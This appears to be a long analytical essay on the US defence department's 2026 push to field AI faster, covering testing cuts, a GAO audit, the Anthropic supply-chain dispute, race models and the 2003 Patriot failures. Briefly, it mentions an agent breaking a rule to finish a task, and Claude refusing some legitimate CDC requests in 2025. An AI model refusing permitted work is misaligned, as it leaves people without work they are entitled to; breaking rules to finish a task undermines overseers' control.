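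In AI research, imperfect alignment ranges from a chatbot ignoring a word limit to an agent breaking a rule to finish its task. No developer has a perfectly aligned model, so an army that insisted on one could not use any frontier models. An army therefore has to decide how much misbehaviour to accept in each job, and Hegseth does not address this.

He may have meant only that officials should not wait until every office agrees, which is common advice in any large organisation. Elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for agreement between documents, as when he tells the AI office to make sure existing guidance "aligns with" his orders.

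Most AI researchers would assume the technical meaning, especially since the next passage is about frontier models. Officials need to know which meaning Hegseth intended, because the technical one would let them field a model that sometimes disobeys, rather than just proceed without a meeting.

### The case for speed

Soldiers can die waiting for equipment that already exists. In February 2005 Marine commanders in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 armoured vehicles with V-shaped hulls, which deflect the blast of a bomb under the road. Roadside bombs were then the main cause of death among American troops in Iraq. The defence department did not buy such vehicles in large numbers until 2007, when Robert Gates, the defence secretary, made them its top priority. The department's inspector general later criticised the Marine Corps for not acting on the request in time.

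Officials also have personal reasons to be too cautious. They may have to explain themselves to Congress if they approve a bad system, whereas nobody can name the people who would have been saved by a good system that was delayed. A secretary who wants a sensible balance may therefore have to push hard for speed and argue for it more bluntly than he would in an academic discussion.

Hegseth's second argument is that people learn things from using a tool in the field that they cannot learn in a laboratory. He wants feedback from operators "within days not years" and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. Testers cannot anticipate everything an enemy will try or every way a tired soldier will use a tool. If a trial takes a year, the enemy may have changed its camouflage before it ends.

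The old approval rules also suited hardware better than software. Shipbuilders settle a design and test it thoroughly before they build many copies, because altering a hull later is very expensive. Software firms may change a product every few weeks, so an 18-month review can end up approving an outdated version.

Hegseth also wants offices to accept each other's Authorizations to Operate where they can. These are formal decisions that a program is secure enough to run on a particular system or network. Checking a program again for a similar network adds little, as do repeat reviews of counter-drone equipment.

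Delay can expose soldiers to more AI errors. Hegseth writes that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If he is right, a force that spends a year approving a new model leaves its staff with an older one that makes more mistakes.

These are good arguments, but their strength depends on the system. Suppose software for shooting down drones would save four lives a month, and testing it properly would take three months. The delay would then lead to 12 deaths. Suppose also that the software may have a fault that would make it shoot down a friendly transport aircraft with 60 people aboard, and that testing would certainly find the fault. Testing would save more lives than would be lost to the delay if the chance of the fault were above 20 per cent (12 ÷ 60). Hegseth's ranking would be right if the chance were 5 per cent and wrong if it were 40 per cent, and the best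 way to find out which is closer is to test.

Rushing the armoured vehicles was a reasonable risk partly because they used proven technology that engineers understood. The department tested them while factories were already building more. Even so, some of the tall, heavy vehicles rolled over on poor roads. Engineers are much less familiar with new frontier models, so the same haste carries more risk.

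### Fewer testers

In May 2025, eight months before the strategy, Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 to 46 and ended the office's contractor support. He expected to save more than $300 million a year and said a review had found functions that were redundant, not essential and not required by law. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge, independently of the weapon buyers, whether weapons work in realistic conditions.

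The office mainly oversees large weapons programmes, so the cut probably matters more for the testing of AI inside weapons than for the testing of chatbots. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and it now has half as many people to check that programmes follow it. Hegseth may be right that some of the work was redundant. Checking his claim would mean comparing the faults the office caught before and after the cut, and it may take several years for enough weapons to reach their trials.

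According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the GAO made 13 recommendations in its December 2025 review of the department's weapon-testing policies. The auditors shared Hegseth's aim of getting weapons to troops sooner, but they favour early and repeated testing. That is hard to do with fewer testers, unless the armed services' own test organisations take on the extra work.

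### What the auditors found in October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the GAO published an audit of how the department puts its responsible AI policies into practice. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the June 2022 plan remained incomplete in April 2026. The department had finished 55 per cent of them in almost four years. That figure is only a rough guide to progress, because it counts a minor guidance note and a major testing tool equally.

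The Responsible AI Division was allowed to employ ten people from 2023, but in February 2026 it had three, for a department with more than 300 AI projects under way. The council through which the division coordinates with the rest of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. When meetings resumed, the council still had no charter setting out who was responsible for what or how often it should meet.

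That lapse began under the previous administration and ended five months before Hegseth signed the January 2026 strategy memorandum, so the strategy did not cause it. More recently, officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the AI office was reorganising under Michael. Hegseth therefore ordered much faster adoption when the department already had too few staff responsible for safe adoption and no firm plan to hire more.

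The auditors also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, each from a different part of the department. The projects include tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. Most teams had taken at least first steps to apply the department's responsible AI tenets. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to KJZZ. This is fairly reassuring, since nearly every such system has risks and a team has to find them before it can reduce them, so the four projects that did not report any may be more worrying.

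Ten projects are too few to draw conclusions about the more than 300. If the auditors had drawn the ten at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). But they selected the projects rather than drawing them at random, so even that range does not apply. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have decided yet how to monitor its system.

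Even a small sample can prove that a problem exists, and in this one at least three teams developing military AI could not say whether anyone would monitor it closely in use. This matters for the argument about learning in the field, because an army can learn little from its mistakes if nobody records them.

The auditors say responsible AI practices help the department adopt AI faster, and warn that the staffing shortage and the council's weak position could delay fielding, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The department agreed with both of their recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage.

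Some evidence supports the auditors' view. Officials from four parts of the department said that during the council's lapse they ran into problems that working together could have eased. Six of the ten parts surveyed said that sharing tools and lessons would help them apply the tenets. For example, if one team works out how to test a targeting program for bias towards certain terrain, another can use the method instead of spending months developing its own. Hegseth's plan for offices to accept each other's security approvals relies on the same kind of sharing.

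These are officials' opinions, though, and the auditors did not measure how long projects took with and without such help. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology goes further than the evidence supports when he says that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". The two overlap a great deal, because a targeting program that hits the wrong building is both irresponsible and ineffective, but a surveillance program can work well and still break the law.

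### What have the projects produced?

The seven projects' demonstrations were due by 9 July 2026, but as of early December the department does not appear to have published any results. It has good reason to keep results on tactics and intelligence secret, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether any project met its deadline.

The best public figures are for GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial models. Michael said in June 2026 that its users had grown from 80,000 to 1.5 million, about half of the department's three million people, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* (2026). The growth shows that the department, which often takes years to introduce software, can distribute a tool quickly, though the count includes people who tried it once and stopped.

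As an example of its value, Michael said that staff use it to help draft the reports that Congress requires from the department. This probably saves a lot of tedious work, but mistakes in these reports matter more than they might seem to, because Congress relies on them to supervise the department.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause became part of a dispute between the department and Anthropic that had begun the previous autumn. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, the American AI company's language model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. The department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.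 Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its limits. The company agreed to drop most of them and kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the department would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

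Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The department made the designation formal on 3 March, and within days gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

The department argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that no company should have a "veto power" over operations. On this view, a commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a software company to decide. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December 2025, expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

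He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier makes operations uncertain if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

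Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He thought existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, so a promise to follow it would not protect Americans enough. He told the department that Anthropic based its limits on what it knew about how its models fail, and several times offered to help the department switch suppliers. He said the company had never objected to a particular operation. The government does not dispute that he told the department, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection to the operation Michael cited.

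Anthropic's limit is in a contract, so it holds until both sides agree to drop it. The department could argue that the limit duplicates its own rules on autonomous weapons, which already require realistic testing and so should keep a weapon that relied on Claude and failed its trials out of the field. But the department can change those rules, and it had just told officials to clear away policies that slow them down.

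### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the department has deployed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

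Lin also thought officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. Several agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though she stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

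The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The case centred on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work as the buyer needs. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic has no remote switch, but the judges did not consider this decisive, because the company trains every new version and the department cannot keep using old ones indefinitely. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI regulation.

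Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a company openly enforcing its published terms. She warned that any firm that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The judges also saw the limits differently. Lin described Anthropic's usage policy for the department as a purely contractual limit that the company has no technical means of enforcing. The majority in Washington pointed to Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a contract governs what customers may do and training affects what a model will do. In 2025 the commercial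 version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nobody suggested malice, but the episode shows that a supplier's training can interfere with legitimate government work.

At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). If these concerns justify excluding Claude, they also justify spending more than 30 days checking any other frontier model. The department can answer that it trusts its other suppliers to fix problems the way it wants, which may shorten disputes about faults but does not help anyone find them.

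The department also lost time by removing Claude. Hegseth had praised the model's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and his staff then had to spend up to six months replacing it. In this case he ranked control over a model's use above both speed and access to the best technology.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

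As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court takes the case and overturns the decision, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. The September ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products.

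## Does competition between states lead them to cut safety?

A government that fears a rival has a motive to cut safety, which means accepting less testing or a higher risk of failure to field a system sooner. Governments keep most test records secret, so it is hard to observe how often they do this. Researchers have therefore relied mainly on mathematical models, along with one recent experiment. In the models, two governments can each act sensibly and still take risks that neither wants, but only under certain conditions. Much depends on how far caution slows a state down.

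### Does "arms race" fit military AI?

Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that it mostly does not. Political scientists usually identify an arms race by unusually fast growth in both rivals' military spending, as when Britain and Germany built battleships before 1914. When Scharre wrote, AI took up less than one per cent of the American defence budget. He also pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Armed forces worldwide have bought computers, another general-purpose technology, without anyone calling it an arms race.

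Scharre still expected competition to do harm. A military that believes its rival is about to field a new system may shorten its own testing, and the rival may then do the same. Faster machines on both sides could also speed up fighting until commanders lose control of it. Both dangers can arise without a surge in spending if officials believe that the other side is close to fielding a new system.

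The budget figures have changed since 2021, and the Trump administration now wants $46 billion for AI infrastructure, nearly half of what Britain plans to spend on defence in a year. Congress may refuse much of it, though, and a build-up by one country would not show that states are racing. Without Chinese figures, outsiders cannot check whether each side's spending follows the other's. The best sign that China responded to the United States is still that Chinese interest in military AI grew soon after the "Third Offset" announcement.

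Official language is stronger evidence of a race, at least in Washington. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several examples. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), and in September 2026 Donald Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND, the editors expect the American–Chinese contest over AGI to intensify.

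These statements are about the most capable general AI, and only partly about weapons. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, some American officials are hurrying to beat a rival that has other priorities. But a country that isn't racing to superintelligence can still be rushing to develop drones, and Xi Jinping has told his forces to develop "intelligent" combat capabilities faster.

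Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is a risk even if no race exists. Such talk makes it harder to discuss safety and cooperation openly, and it may persuade a rival to start racing. If a race begins, they expect developers to cut corners on safety and the chance of conflict to rise.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, and that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. The ban never became law, so these warnings did not decide the outcome. The effect of such talk is also hard to separate from the effect of the fear behind it, since officials who speak of a race may already have decided to hurry.

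### A game with two states

Suppose two states are developing the same kind of military system, and each must choose between going fast and being careful. The winner gains an advantage worth 10 points. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a fast state beats a careful one 90 per cent of the time. A careful winner causes no accidents, but a fast winner has a 30 per cent chance of causing one, in which case each side loses L points.

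Let L be 10. If both states are careful, each can expect 5 points, which is half the prize. If both go fast, each can still expect 5 points from the prize but loses 3 to accidents (0.3 × 10), leaving 2. A fast state with a careful rival can expect 9 points from the prize and loses 2.7 to accidents, leaving 6.3. The careful rival can expect only 1 point from the prize and loses the same 2.7, leaving −1.7.

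| Expected points at L = 10 (this state, rival) | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| This state careful | 5, 5 | −1.7, 6.3 |
| This state fast | 6.3, −1.7 | 2, 2 |

A state scores higher by going fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 6.3 points instead of 5 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of −1.7 if the rival goes fast. Both states therefore go fast and get 2 points each, although they would get 5 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A state that slows down alone gives up most of its chance of winning but lowers the risk of an accident only from 30 to 27 per cent, because its fast rival will probably win anyway.

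More serious accidents change the result. Going fast against a careful rival is worth 9 − 0.27L points. When L is above about 14.8, this is less than the 5 points each state gets when both are careful, so neither gains by going fast alone. But going fast remains the best response to a fast rival until L reaches about 133. Between those two values, both states being careful and both going fast are stable outcomes, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At L = 20, a state does better by being careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 71 per cent likely to be careful too. At L = 40, that threshold falls to 29 per cent.

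*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports a similar result for two AI firms that can change speed at any time. At intermediate levels of risk, there are two stable outcomes, one where both firms race and one where both slow down. Faster progress in safety research favours slowing down but does not rule out a race.

Fear of losing makes mutual care harder to sustain. If the losing state misses the prize and also loses 10 points, the gap between winning and losing doubles, and so does the accident cost needed to make mutual care stable, to about 29.6. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which players think coming second would be so terrible that they race however large the catastrophe might be. Few military systems carry such high stakes. For example, a state does not lose its independence because it gets planning software a year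 late.

The assumption that a fast state wins 90 per cent of the time matters just as much. If a fast state beat a careful one only 60 per cent of the time, then at L = 10 a state would do better to be careful whatever its rival did (5 points against 4.2 if the rival is careful, and 2.2 against 2 if the rival is fast). A government that can make testing quicker therefore also has less to gain from skipping it, which is a strategic reason to start testing early, as the GAO recommends.

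The game leaves out that governments can be partly careful, that they can respond next year to what a rival did this year, and that careful states have accidents too. In the game, an accident also hurts both sides equally, whereas a drone that fires on its own side mainly hurts the state that rushed it. That state has a reason to test its drones even if it cares nothing for its rival. A fast winner in the game keeps the prize after an accident, but a state whose weapon fails in a war may lose the battle. These last two simplifications make haste look more attractive than it often is. But a minister who expects to leave office before anything goes wrong may worry about accidents less than the players in the game do.

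### Enmity, the number of rivals and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team chooses its level of caution on a scale.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

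A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, teams differ little in capability, so any of them can overtake the others by cutting safety.

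In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level slightly improves its chance of winning, which matters more when enmity is high. It also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* when there are *n* teams. The two effects balance when the safety level *s* = μ/(*en*), where *e* is enmity, or at complete safety if that value is above 1. More enmity and more teams both lower the safety level.

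Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. These formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
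| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If two teams instead know each other's capability, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, the leader can't safely choose complete safety. The runner-up could then win by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.8, which it would prefer to losing, worth only 0.5. The leader therefore has to cut safety until the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking, which happens at a level of 0.4, the lead divided by the enmity. To win, the runner-up would then have to go below 0.2, and losing is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5). A team that knows its rival is close behind is therefore under more pressure to cut safety than one that knows nothing.

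The table does not show that states should keep their capabilities secret, because a defence ministry always knows something about its own forces and so cannot be in the safest column. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states that are developing a dangerous military technology. In their model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, the race is less risky if all capabilities are public than if each state knows only its own, except when even a small lead nearly always decides who wins.

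States will often have to guess at their rivals' AI capabilities, because AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out. The supposed "missile gap" of the 1950s shows how badly officials can misjudge a rival's numbers of even large weapons.

The model fits a race to one decisive breakthrough much better than it fits most military AI. In the model, the race has a finishing line and only the winner can cause a disaster. With drones or targeting software, the state that comes second also fields a system that can fail. The finding about enmity is easier to apply, because it depends only on how much a state minds a rival's success. For example, a US lead gives Britain, an ally, little reason to skip tests.

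### When does the state that is behind gamble?

A runner-up can make a race more dangerous by staying close, as in the example above. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled two states that can deploy a new technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. They found that the danger can also fall when the runner-up catches up.

If the two states are only moderately hostile, or if the trailing state has little capability, the trailing state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. It has little to gain from a gamble that it would probably lose or does not badly need to win. A bitter rival that is only slightly behind uses the technology before catching up, because it has a real chance of winning if it cuts corners on safety and expects to lose if it waits. Once it draws level, it can compete without taking such a large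 risk, so the danger to both states falls.

If this is right, a government cannot count on a longer lead to make it safer. A very large lead may persuade a rival to stop competing, but a small lead over a bitter enemy may be more dangerous than a tie. American officials who describe China as both hostile and close behind are describing the situation in which a rival has the most reason to take risks.

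Safer technology does not always reduce the danger either. Suppose a state avoids its most powerful weapon, which has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and uses a weaker one with a 5 per cent chance. Engineers then reduce the powerful weapon's risk to 12 per cent, and the government decides that this is acceptable and switches to it. The risk the state takes has risen from 5 to 12 per cent. A further improvement to below 5 per cent would leave everyone safer than before. Economists call this response to safer technology risk compensation. In the model, it can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety work when states are not already using the riskiest technologies.

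### How much slower would rivals go together?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the difference between racing and slowing down together. The model is about AI companies, but companies and states both gain by arriving first, and both count only part of the harm that their speed may cause.

In Gan's calibrated model, three identical companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys the stakes of all three. Safety knowledge grows with time, so a slower company usually reaches each level of capability with better protection. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also argues,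 without a calibrated model, that a race leaves less time for safety research at every stage.

Gan calculates how much an additional month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. If one rule slowed all three companies equally, a reduction of 0.25 per cent a month would be enough, because no company would fall behind. A company racing the others accepts the delay only if it reduces the danger by about 8.3 per cent, 33 times as much. The formula for this figure is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of companies (3) and *r* is the monthly loss from waiting (0.25 per cent). The second term represents the contest, where κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning (7.5 per cent) and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (one half).

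| Case | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without a time limit | 69 months | 6% |

If only one company adopted the common rule's slow pace, its rivals would reduce the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, which is only 27 per cent of the reduction achieved when the rule binds every company. Requiring every company to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power would lower the chance of catastrophe only to about 54 per cent, because the companies would also put more into capability research.

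Gan's numbers rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that companies would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. The unlimited rule is also extreme, because it nearly halts capability research, leaving it only 0.06 per cent of computing power.

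In the model, delay reduces the danger only because safety research produces results. Without those results, a slower pace would mean more months of exposure to a dangerous system, so racing companies would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. Postponing a new military system likewise has drawbacks but no benefits if nobody uses the time for testing or repairs.

### What did people do in a simulated race?

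In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) reported what volunteers did when they faced such a choice. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people with an average age of 28.5. Of these, 44 per cent were South African and 11 per cent were Polish.

The researchers put the volunteers in pairs and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

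A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In the 90 per cent group, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each over nine rounds, compared with about 7 each for two who always chose Unsafe.

| Maximum risk of a setback | People | Share of Unsafe choices from round two |
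|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but they found practically no difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

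The 10 per cent group chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a small to moderate difference. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers added the group later and its mix of nationalities was different. South Africans made up 69 per cent of its members, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. After adjusting for nationality and other traits, the researchers found no significant difference.

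Rivals' behaviour mattered more. In the simpler analyses, the odds that a person would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the other player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. This is consistent with people copying a rival's haste, but the researchers warn that it does not prove cause and effect, because both players' choices depend on everything that happened earlier in the race.

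The title's claim about falling behind has much weaker support. It comes from an analysis the researchers chose after seeing that their original predictions had failed. In one of the four versions that included race position, each additional step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34 per cent, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048). The results from the other three versions were not statistically significant, and in the two simplest versions the estimate was in the opposite direction.

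The experiment also had no comparison group that played without a rival, so it cannot show that competition made people less careful. The risk fell only on the person who took it, whereas a military accident may also kill civilians or start a war. Volunteers playing for a few pounds are a poor substitute for officers and ministers who have staff, advisers and legal duties.

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and support might fall if a rival state pulled ahead.

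### Does caution hand the lead to a less careful rival?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks governments have drawn the wrong conclusion from competition. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down a great deal, and speed without rules makes the country safer overall, and he rejects all three assumptions.

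The performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months, so a government that permanently gives up a safety rule may gain only a few months' advantage. But a small gap also supports the case against slowing down, because a country that stops for a year may fall behind a rival that was only months behind it.

On the second assumption, Abiri cites companies that say good governance makes their work more efficient, and research that found environmental rules had only small effects on competitiveness. This is indirect evidence about weapons, because pollution limits do not require a firm to prove how a learning system will behave when an enemy is trying to fool it.

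He disputes the third assumption by arguing that deregulation makes propaganda, cyberattacks and biological weapons easier in the next few years, and could later lead governments to deploy AI they cannot control. Many of the rules he defends, such as disclosure requirements and the screening of DNA orders, would hardly delay a military programme, so a government could keep them and still field drones quickly. His argument is therefore stronger against removing civilian rules than against Pete Hegseth's attempt to shorten the defence department's own procedures.

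The usual reply is that a country which slows down alone lets a less careful rival take the lead, and that the rival then builds the dangerous system anyway, leaving the careful country with less influence over how others use it. Two of the models support this. In the two-state game at L = 10, a state that is careful alone falls from 2 points to −1.7 and barely reduces the risk of an accident. In Gan's model, a company that restrains itself achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

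The reply is weaker when an accident would mainly hurt the state that caused it. An army gains nothing by being the first to field a targeting program that often mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones. The reply is also weaker when caution means three months of trials rather than an end to research, because the leading state can use part of its lead for the trials. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when all competitors know each other's capabilities, a leader whose advantage doubles can double its safety level, up to complete safety, without losing the race. But if the leader uses too much of its lead, a bitter rival may see a chance to gamble.

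The reply also assumes that the rival is less careful. Outsiders know very little about how the Chinese military tests AI, and some Chinese defence writers have warned against haste. A government that wrongly expects its rival to be careless can become less careful itself and lead the rival to do the same. In the two-state game at L = 20, two states that would both prefer mutual care will both go fast if each thinks the other has only an even chance of being careful.

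## What has been seen where military AI was fielded quickly?

Mathematical models can show why a state might cut testing, but the consequences can be seen only in real operations, and some of these are much better documented than others. Official inquiries closely examined the Patriot missile's failures in 2003, while most of what outsiders know about AI in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine comes from official statements, unnamed officers and journalists.

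### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies objects on its radar and can launch missiles at them with little human input. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, so it did not learn from data as newer AI does, but its crews had the same problem of supervising a machine that works faster than they can. It is an example of heavy automation in unsuitable conditions rather than of a rushed system, because the US Army had used Patriots since the 1980s.

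In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The software had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Two days later a Patriot locked on to an American F-16, and the following week another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, according to SpaceNews.

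The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence department, found three main weaknesses. The electronic system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones performed very poorly. Batteries received little information from other radars, so a crew could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained crews to trust the software. Brookings explains that this automatic procedure would have suited the heavy missile attack that planners expected. Instead, Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights.

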